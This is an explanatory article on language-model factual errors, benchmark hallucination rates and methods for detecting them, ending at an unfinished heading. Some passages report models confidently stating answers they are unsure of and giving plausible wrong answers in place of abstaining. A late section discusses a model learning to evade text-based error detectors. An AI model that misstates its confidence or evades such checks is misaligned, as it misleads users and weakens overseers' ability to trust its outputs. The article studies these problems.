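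Exact answers are easier to get wrong than vague ones. A model that guesses the season of a stranger's birthday is right about one time in four, far more often than one that guesses the date. References are an extreme case because the author, title, journal, year and pages all have to match. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics and checked the references. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the cited works did not exist, and with GPT-4, 18% did not. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. About 26% of all GPT-3.5's references and 62% of GPT-4's therefore cited real works without substantive errors.

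Supplying a document gives the model better material, but a long document brings its own errors. Nelson Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models a stack of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the document came first or last. When it was in the middle, accuracy could drop by more than 20%, and in the worst cases it fell below the 56% that the model scored with no documents. Current models accept much more text. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, takes up to a million tokens, but a user can't infer from that limit how reliably the model will find one sentence on page 400.

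The language of the question also matters, particularly when most writing about the fact is in another language. Google's ECLeKTic test consists of questions in 12 languages about facts from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 12.1% of this model's answers were incorrect, the lowest share among the models compared. The test is deliberately hard, so this figure doesn't predict the error rate for ordinary questions in Swahili or Welsh. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of language, because a fact with an article in only one language is usually obscure in every language.

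Most of these effect sizes come from models more than three years old, and newer models make fewer mistakes. The warning signs should stay useful for longer where their causes remain. A fact that appears once in the training text is still hard to learn, and the training text still doesn't cover events after a model's cutoff. The trouble models have with the middle of a long document looks more like a weakness that developers can train away.

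### Many claims in one answer

Long answers are risky for a simpler reason, which is that they make more claims. If each of n claims has a probability p of being false, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a text with 50 claims, or about two pages of factual prose, has about a 64% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

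| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |

To have a 95% chance of an error-free text with 50 claims, a user would need a model that gets only about one claim in a thousand wrong.

Errors in real texts are rarely independent. A model builds each sentence on the ones it has already written, so if it puts a battle in the wrong year, it may also get the general's age and the reigning king wrong. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, a text of 50 claims has one error on average, whether or not the errors are independent. But dependence changes how many texts contain errors. Suppose the 50 claims fall into ten groups of five, and the claims in each group are either all right or all wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, but a text with any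 errors has at least five. If all 50 claims were either right or wrong together, 98% of texts would have no errors, and in the other 2% every claim would be wrong.

Subjects also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a user's requests concern well-covered subjects, with an error rate of 0.2% per claim, and half concern obscure ones, with a rate of 3.8%. The average is still 2%, but a text with 50 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error if the subject is well covered and an 86% chance if it is obscure. The 64% calculated from the average is wrong for both.

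Errors that cluster in a few texts do more damage to those texts, but readers are more likely to discover them by checking a few claims. A check of five random claims out of 50 will find an error 10% of the time if one of the 50 is false, and about 42% of the time if five are.

Sewon Min and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by ChatGPT into single claims and found that Wikipedia supported only 58% of them. Errors were more common in claims about obscure people and in claims that came later in a biography. Applying a single error rate to a whole text can therefore understate how many errors to expect near the end.

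### How often the leading models are wrong

Benchmarks provide error rates for current models, but on questions that the testers chose for their difficulty. One of the most up-to-date is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Each response counts as correct, partly correct, incorrect, or missing because the model declined to answer.

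Artificial Analysis publishes three figures from these results. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions neither raise nor lower it. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including abstentions. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

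Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly. A newspaper could report this result as "right 79% of the time" or "hallucinates 57% of the time", and readers would think the two figures described different models.

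In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported the accuracy and hallucination rates of Fable's predecessors on the older version of the test. These two rates determine the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
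| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |

Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy and the share of wrong answers each rose by 1.8 percentage points. The newer model declined fewer questions, and about half of its extra answers were wrong. Anthropic reported the same pattern in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Despite the higher accuracy, a user who wanted to avoid false statements was slightly worse off. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

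Google's models are at the other end of the trade-off. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest hallucination rate on v1.1, at 4%, so it must have answered fewer than 5% of all questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. Its net score was at most 64, the score of the third-placed entry, so its accuracy was at most about 66%. It therefore gave a partial answer or no answer to at least about a third of the questions.

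Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. Suppose that Gemini 4 Carbon got 60% of answers right, and therefore 1.6% wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, Fable 5.2 scores 67 points per 100 questions and Gemini about 58. If a wrong answer loses two points, Gemini leads by about 57 to 55. Fable would therefore be the better choice for a pub quiz, and Gemini probably the better choice for drug doses.

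A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the lowest rate, 1%, on the original version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. A model can achieve such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, and a very small model knows few of the answers. On the same page, GPT-6 Astra ranks first on the net score with 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

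Abstaining reduces accuracy so much because models separate their right answers from their wrong ones imperfectly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gives, the model would have to discard more than half of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, it would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to about 37 right and 2 wrong, and would decline the other 61. The paper found that most leading models rarely decline to answer, so the errors remain.

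Models have improved quickly. In November 2025, the best models tested by Artificial Analysis (2025) gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead on accuracy, with a hallucination rate of 88%. A year later, Fable 5.2 gives more than six right answers for every wrong one.

The size of the improvement is harder to state because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed test questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the harder version and Fable 5.1 scored 67% on the earlier one, so the 12-point difference understates the improvement by an unknown amount.

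Comparisons between different tests are even less reliable. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Claude Mythos Preview 70.2% correct on SimpleQA Verified, which Google derived from OpenAI's SimpleQA. Fable 5.2 has 79% on AA-Omniscience v1.1. These scores don't show that Fable 5.2 knows more, because SimpleQA Verified asks short trivia questions and AA-Omniscience asks about professional subjects. Tests also differ in whether the model may search the web, how the grader treats a partly correct answer, and which total the testers divide the errors by to get an error rate.

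None of these rates fits the formula for a text with 50 claims, because benchmarks leave out questions that every model gets right, and ordinary prose is full of claims that easy. Fable 5.2's 12% error rate is a reasonable guess for a hard professional question that it answers from memory, but much too high for a claim such as "Paris is the capital of France".

### How well readers spot errors

Users rarely consult a benchmark before they believe an answer. They read it and form an impression of whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate that impression is.

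The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answer multiple-choice questions from subjects such as science and the humanities, and had GPT-4o answer trivia questions. They used the probabilities inside each model to work out how confident it was in each answer. The model then wrote an explanation of its answer. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers. For each one, they saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

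On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. However, Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, including many on which the model was unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident on any such set.

That objection doesn't apply to their other main result, which concerns whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% of the time for GPT-3.5, 75% for PaLM 2 and 78% for GPT-4o. The confidence of people who read the explanations was higher for the right one 59%, 60% and 59% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information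 about their errors, and the explanations conveyed hardly any of it. General optimism about chatbots cannot lower these figures, because they depend only on the order of the ratings.

Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also had to answer the questions themselves, with the model's help. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions, so their doubts were a poor indicator of its errors. Most of them lacked expertise in the subjects and had no better alternative, so their trust in the model was reasonable.

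Müller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and others in which a language model's help made people better at checking claims, but worse when the model was convincingly wrong. They also cite evidence that readers think an answer is more faithful to its source when it merely repeats the wording of their question.

Müller and colleagues asked 193 people without professional experience of AI to try to provoke chatbots into errors and then rate the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for whether the sources could be verified, and 0.09 for whether the presentation was free of deception. Even people who were looking for errors rated the answers higher for factual accuracy than for presentation. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, however, so the ratings may be too high or too low.

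### Questions that look easy

People also form expectations before they ask. If a colleague can solve a hard equation, we assume they can add. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this kind of inference in 2024, using about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. Participants saw whether one question had been answered correctly and predicted performance on another. Their predictions followed consistent patterns that the models' abilities did not match. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people trusted the capable models on questions those models got wrong.

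In the same year, Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared successive models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But users could not count on the larger and more heavily trained models to avoid mistakes, even on the easiest questions. These models also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had avoided the question.

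Newer models still fail on some questions that look easy. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions about everyday choices like the trip to the car wash, in which an obvious detail suggests one option but a practical requirement rules it out. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. On 2,925 questions about similar scientists, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. In one of their examples, a model may pick Albert Einstein over Enrico Fermi as the physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity".

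Hu and colleagues designed these questions to mislead models and turned off web search, so the error rates are a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary requests. But the best model made about a tenth as many mistakes as the worst on the same everyday questions, so this weakness is not a fixed property of language models. Users can watch for a condition that makes their case an exception, such as a "not" or a requirement that overrides the usual answer. Such a question looks easy to a person because the condition settles it, but the model may answer as if the condition were absent.

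### Hedges, length and warnings

If readers judge an answer by its wording, a provider can change what they believe by changing the wording. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in a second round of experiments by having the models rewrite their explanations to begin with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". They also varied the length. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest versions stated only the answer and the degree of certainty, in about nine words.

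As one would hope, readers trusted answers with "I am not sure" least. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, although the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a measure where guessing would score 50%, they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, a difference too small to count as real. A long explanation is therefore a reason for more caution, since it raises the reader's confidence and adds claims that may be false.

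Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers of these explanations judged the model's reliability more accurately and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. People who know an answer is doubtful still may not know the right one, so a hedge mainly helps those who can look elsewhere or put off the decision.

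The wording of a hedge also matters. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and others, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal versions such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The first-person hedge reduced people's reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it.

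A general warning is cruder, because it comes with true and false answers alike. In a 2024 study by Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues, 419 people rated answers that were accurate, slightly false or badly false. Those who saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate were better at recognising the false ones, and the warning had no significant effect on how truthful they found the accurate ones. A plausible reason is that it prompted them to read more carefully.

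This is good evidence that a warning can work once, on people who are paying attention to a rating task. Chatbots show a similar warning under every conversation for months, and readers may stop noticing it. The warning also doesn't indicate which answers to check, and it may mainly help the provider in a dispute over who was responsible for an error.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when the system made them think before accepting it, or when its explanation made the answer easier to check. Explanations that merely looked authoritative did not help. Citations could help when they link to the right paragraph, which makes checking easy, but a row of links that nobody opens may increase trust more than accuracy.

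As models improve, users may also check less. Li and colleagues argue that a more accurate model can therefore increase blind trust and make some harms worse, which they call the "accuracy paradox", but they don't measure the effect. Suppose a new model cuts the share of false answers from 10% to 2%, and its users stop checking. They now accept false answers 2% of the time, which is worse than before only if they used to catch more than 80% of the old model's errors. People who judge answers by how they are written catch far fewer than that, as Steyvers and colleagues' participants showed, so they gain from the better model even if they trust it blindly. A lawyer who used to look up every citation, and no longer does, could end up accepting more false ones.

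## Can a model's own answers reveal that it is wrong?

Steyvers and colleagues showed that people who read a model's explanations could hardly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, although the probabilities inside the model separated them fairly well. Users can try to recover some of this information by asking the model how sure it is, reading the probabilities of its words if the provider releases them, or asking the same question several times to see whether the answer changes. These methods mostly find errors that the model is uncertain about.

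Researchers usually score such methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a method assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

Even a method with a good AUROC misses many errors. Suppose a method has an AUROC of 0.79, its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and the user accepts false alarms on 10% of the right answers. The method then catches about 44% of the wrong answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, then of every 100 answers, the method flags 9 right ones and about 4 wrong ones, and misses about 6 wrong ones.

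### Asking for a confidence figure

The method that takes the least compute is to have the model state the probability that its answer is right. This needs no extra query, whereas comparing k answers takes k queries (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026). But the stated probability is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence, which may not match how often its own answers are right.

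The confidence figures that recent large models give nevertheless carry some information. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models on three sets of open questions. When the models reasoned before giving an answer and a confidence figure, the average AUROC was 0.72. Asking five times and averaging the figures attached to the same answer raised it to 0.81. A single query that required the models to list several candidate answers, with probabilities adding up to 100%, gave an average of 0.77.

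How far a user can trust a model's stated confidence depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some questions had answers that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. It graded the models by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A wrong answer scores 0.81 if given with 90% confidence and 0.09 if given with 30%. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average.

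Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103 each (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest, came last with 0.367. The Brier score depends partly on accuracy, but accuracy alone doesn't explain the best results. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right, and a model with the same accuracy that always stated 82.7% confidence would have scored 0.143.

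Small models do much worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) found that four models with 4 to 8 billion weights stated higher confidence for invented answers than for correct ones, with scores between 0.28 and 0.36.

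Wang and Zhang also tested one of those four models, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights, and its stated confidence scored between 0.71 and 0.74. The reversal therefore can't be a fixed property of the model. The questions probably explain much of the difference. Half of Mason and Anand's questions were about things that do not exist or that nobody could know, such as a syndrome with a made-up name. The prompts also differed, since Wang and Zhang had the model reason before stating its confidence. High stated confidence is therefore modest evidence that the answer to an ordinary trivia question is right, but it may be useless if the question itself contains a mistake.

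### Reading word probabilities

With grey-box access, a user can see the probabilities the model gave to the possible next words at each step. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, is the usual measure of their spread. It is 0 if one word has a probability of 100%, and about 1.39 if four words are equally likely. High average entropy over the whole answer suggests that the answer was a guess. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the check needs no further queries.

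Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, with eight sets of questions. The average entropy had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.75. A score they devised, which combines the average with the highest entropy in the answer, did about equally well on this model, at 0.62 to 0.74.

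Entropy mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. A model may give almost all its probability to Paris as the capital of France but split it between starting with "Paris" and "It's Paris", so entropy is high although the answer is correct. It is worse when false answers have low entropy. Mason and Anand found that invented citations had lower entropy than real ones. They explain that a model can fluently fill in a standard format such as "Smith et al., 2024", whereas a real reference requires particular details, which the model predicts with less certainty. A check based on entropy would therefore flag real references more often than invented ones.

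### Asking the question again

SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, checks a model's answers without access to its internals. It gives the model the same prompt several more times and compares the new answers with the first. *BEACON* (2026) lists three ways to compare them: by shared words, by similarity of meaning, or by how likely one answer is to contradict another. If the model made up a detail, the new answers will often contain a different one. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday.

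A user can do the same by hand, but should open a new conversation each time. Otherwise the earlier answer is part of the input, and the model may repeat it.

For short answers, the comparison can be very simple. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two models with 3 billion weights on trivia questions and found that counting shared words worked about as well as more elaborate methods. This is weak evidence that the methods perform equally well, because each model answered only 5 to 12 of the 200 questions correctly, which makes the estimates very imprecise.

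If the wording of a question causes an error, repeating the question word for word may simply reproduce it. Kim and colleagues' test, described above, therefore varies the phrasing. For multiple-choice questions, one can change the order of the options. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) gives the example of two versions of Llama 3 that made the same mistake on a medical question. When the options were reshuffled, the version trained to follow instructions kept choosing the same wrong answer, while the other did not. The error looks like a misconception in the first version and a guess in the other, a difference that could not be seen from asking the question only once.

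### Semantic entropy

Sebastian Farquhar and three colleagues at Oxford turned this idea into a measure of uncertainty about meaning instead of wording. Their procedure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* has three steps:

1. Put the question to the model ten times, with the temperature at 1 so that the answers can vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model, in their case GPT-3.5, judges this.
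3. Work out the probability p(c) of each group c, and from these the entropy:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If the provider releases word probabilities, p(c) comes from the probabilities of the answers in the group. If not, p(c) is the group's share of the ten answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that using this share worked about as well, so the method also works on closed models.

Suppose we ask a model ten times where someone earned a doctorate. Regardless of wording, six answers name Carnegie Mellon, three name MIT and one names Harvard. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, which is about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same university, and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if each named a different one.

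Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. It requires ten extra queries, and a program must then group the answers. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, which takes 9 comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ. Each comparison has to run in both directions.

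Grouping can also go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in different groups, so it wrongly reported that the model was uncertain.

Later tests have given mixed results:

| Test | Model | Word probabilities | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villani and colleagues, eight question sets | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 0.57–0.78 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.53–0.77 |
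| Villani and colleagues, eight question sets | GPT-4o-mini | 0.60–0.75 | 0.48–0.69 | 0.53–0.65 |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?*, trivia | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| *Does the Ranking Hold?*, trivia | Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

On GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy did worse than the average word entropy on all eight question sets, although it took many more queries. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports scores between 0.65 and 0.88 for semantic entropy on small open models. This range is so wide that a score from one model and one kind of question is a poor guide to scores for other models and kinds of question.

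*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a different metric, the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much accuracy improves if one discards the least trusted answers first. Discarding at random scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. When uncertainty came only from gaps in the model's knowledge, three measures of agreement between answers scored between 0.69 and 0.75, and stated confidence scored 0.63. When other sources of uncertainty were added, the agreement measures fell to between 0.32 and 0.39, while stated confidence fell only to 0.54.

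Such a drop makes sense, because answers can differ without being wrong. If we ask a model ten times to name a river in France, it may name the Loire, the Seine and the Rhône. Its semantic entropy is then high even though every answer is correct.

### When the same falsehood comes back

An entropy of 0 means that the model gave the same answer ten times, which is not evidence that the answer is true if the model learned a misconception. Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked models what sport Masahito Noto plays. One answered "baseball" three times, but he plays football. When asked who composed "The Mission", models gave answers that included James Horner and The Doors. These were also wrong, since the composer was Ennio Morricone, but the disagreement between them made the error detectable.

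Darshan and colleagues asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights each question three times. They separated the errors in which at least two answers agreed from those in which all three differed. Disagreement between answers detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but the repeated ones with an AUROC of only 0.34 to 0.55. They acknowledge that most of this gap comes from how they sorted the errors, since repeated errors by definition have little disagreement. But two other measures, which compare the wording or the meaning of the full responses, also detected the repeated errors less well.

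The share of repeated errors matters more to users. It ranged from 59% to 77% in three of the models and from 16% to 30% in the fourth. These figures probably somewhat overstate the share among errors in general, because Darshan and colleagues counted a question as an error only if none of the three answers was right. This leaves out cases in which a model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a wrong one, which are the easiest to catch by asking again.

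*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger test that included GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025. It used data from 53 people on a graduate computer science course, who had asked OpenAI's models hard science questions with four options, 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed, and this shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across all questions, the model's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so an answer with strong agreement was only slightly more likely to be right.

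Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. Its most common answer was right 52% of the time overall and 64% of the time when agreement was strong. When it was prompted to reason step by step, these figures were 58% and 72%. Newer models get many more such questions right, so the error rates are out of date. But the comparison shows that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and users who take consistency as a sign of reliability will then trust it too much. Ding also found that some of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions, which is another reason to reshuffle them.

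In long answers, a model can seem more certain of a false claim when it follows another false claim. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured semantic entropy for false claims by four Qwen3 models. It was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and the later ones were nearly four times as common. This is probably because the model builds on its first false claim, as it does on everything it has already written. It is therefore better to check a late claim in a biography by asking about it in a new conversation, without pasting in the rest of the text.

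### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's misconceptions, so the simplest test is to put the question to both and compare their answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes a test that needs less computation. The second model processes the first model's answer in a single pass, and a program records the probability it assigns to each word. Only the second model's word probabilities are needed, so an open model can check the text of a closed one. The test is aimed at errors that repeating the question to the first model misses, in which that model is certain but wrong.

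*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, however, that the score measures the second model's uncertainty. A weak second model may assign a low probability to a true but obscure fact, or to text in an unfamiliar style.

Agreement between models is good evidence that an answer is right only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, and their errors are independent. They agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so only 2% of the answers they share are wrong. Now suppose they have learned many of the same errors, and agree on the right answer for 70% of questions and on the same wrong answer for 10%. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but one in eight of the answers they share is wrong.

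Different models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models did so in 97% of the cases in which both were wrong. More accurate models made more similar errors than weaker ones, even when they came from different developers. In a smaller check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models also shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Agreement between the best models is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if their errors were independent, though disagreement between two models is still a good reason to check further.

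### Removing doubtful claims

All these methods produce a score, but someone has to decide which scores are too low to trust. Conformal methods use data to choose a cut-off that keeps errors below a chosen rate. In 2024, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied this idea to long answers. A program splits the answer into claims, scores each one, for example by how often it recurs when the model answers again, and keeps only the claims that score above the cut-off.

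Finding the cut-off requires n answers whose claims people have already checked. For each answer, the program finds the lowest cut-off that would delete every false claim. It ranks these cut-offs from lowest to highest and, to keep the error rate at or below α, uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 checked answers and an error rate of 10%, this is the 90th. A new answer also has a lowest cut-off that would delete every false claim, but nobody knows what it is. If the new question is of the same kind as the others, this cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the program deletes every false claim.

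This guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the program then has to delete more claims. If a model repeats a falsehood in every answer, that claim gets the highest possible score, and the program can delete it only by deleting everything. In the example, if 10 of the 99 checked answers contain such a falsehood, the program has to delete every claim in every future answer.

The guaranteed error rate is also an average, so the rate on obscure subjects may be higher. The guarantee may not hold once the questions change or the provider updates the model. Few individual users have 99 checked answers to start from, but a deployer that handles thousands of similar questions, such as a bank, could collect them.

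### Asking whether a citation is real

Many people who doubt a reference ask the chatbot whether it exists. Unless the chatbot searches for it, the reply comes from the same weights that produced the reference. The model has also already presented the reference as fact earlier in the conversation. If it learned to treat a false title as plausible, it has no new information to correct the error.

In a similar test, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether claims from biographies it had written were likely to be true. Its replies separated true claims from false ones less well than semantic entropy did.

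If a user asks a chatbot whether a reference it gave is real, how much a "yes" tells them depends on how often it also says "yes" to invented references. Suppose 30% of its references are invented, and it confirms 95% of the real ones and 70% of the invented ones. After a "yes", the chance that the reference is invented falls only from 30% to 24%. A "no" is more informative, because it raises that chance to 72%. These rates are made up, but any chatbot that tends to confirm its own references will show the same pattern.

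A user can check a reference by asking the model who wrote the work in several new conversations, without suggesting a name. Different answers are a strong sign that the model invented the reference, but getting the same name every time is only weak support for it, because the model may be repeating an error. Searching a library catalogue settles most cases faster.

### Can an observer who sees only text do better?

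Mason and Anand argue that nobody who sees only a model's text can reliably tell honest answers from plausible inventions, however good the model is. In their example, someone asks a model what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and abstains if it does not.

Suppose a model is honest if it does the right thing with a probability of at least 1 − ε in each of the two worlds. A model that sees only the question behaves identically in both, so to be honest it would have to report the conclusion with a probability of at least 1 − ε and also abstain with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If ε is less than one half, these probabilities add up to more than 100%, so no such model can be honest in this sense.

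In a second theorem, the model can consult documents, so it could behave differently in the two worlds. The theorem concerns whether training could teach it to do so. A supervisor rewards the model's answers but can do only a limited amount of checking. If checking the invented conclusion would exceed that limit, the supervisor sees the same question and the same text in both worlds and has to give the same reward. Training therefore pushes the model in the same direction in both. Adding a chain of supervisors doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous one passes on.

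Mason and Anand had a computer check the main proofs, so what remains open is whether the assumptions describe real models and real observers.

The first theorem holds the model fixed while the world changes. In practice, a published study usually leaves traces in the training data, so developers in world A would end up with different weights from developers in world B. The theorem does apply to facts that leave no trace, such as birthdays the training data never mention. For these facts, seeing more than the model's text would not help either, because a fixed model computes the same word probabilities in both worlds. Mason and Anand's way around this theorem is to give the model access to reliable outside sources.

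The second theorem assumes that checking a response takes too much effort. This is realistic for a summary of unpublished data, but not for the title of a dissertation. The theorem also assumes that the observer sees one response and cannot ask again. This second assumption excludes SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, which catch many fabricated claims using only text. If Dr Yamamoto's study does not exist, asking about it in ten new conversations may well produce several different conclusions.

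Mason and Anand reply that these methods still rely on text, which training can shape, so a model could learn to evade them. GPT-4.1's consistent wrong answers suggest that this can happen without anyone intending it. Their argument is a good reason to expect semantic entropy to become less useful, but it doesn't prove that text carries no information now.

In their own experiment, they had four small models answer 200 questions, half of them designed to provoke inventions, and 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. They then used different methods to choose 30% of the responses for checking, and replaced any inventions they found with an abstention. Choosing at random would have raised the share of acceptable responses to about 83%. Choosing by length, since inventions tend to be wordy, raised it to 87.6%. Choosing by word entropy raised it to 90.2%, and adding a search for cited works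 raised it to 91.8%. Length alone therefore achieved more than half of entropy's improvement over random choice.

Mason and Anand prefer entropy because, they argue, ordinary training cannot make a model compute high probabilities for wrong words without also making it less accurate. Their own finding about invented citations is a counterexample. The paper is also inconsistent, associating inventions with high entropy in some passages and with low entropy in others. Word probabilities are useful additional evidence, but checking them can miss a confident falsehood as easily as checking the text can.

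The argument is most convincing in the narrower case where someone receives a single fluent answer, lacks the means to verify it and cannot ask again. A patient who reads a chatbot's summary on a clinic's website may be in that position.

### What closed services still expose

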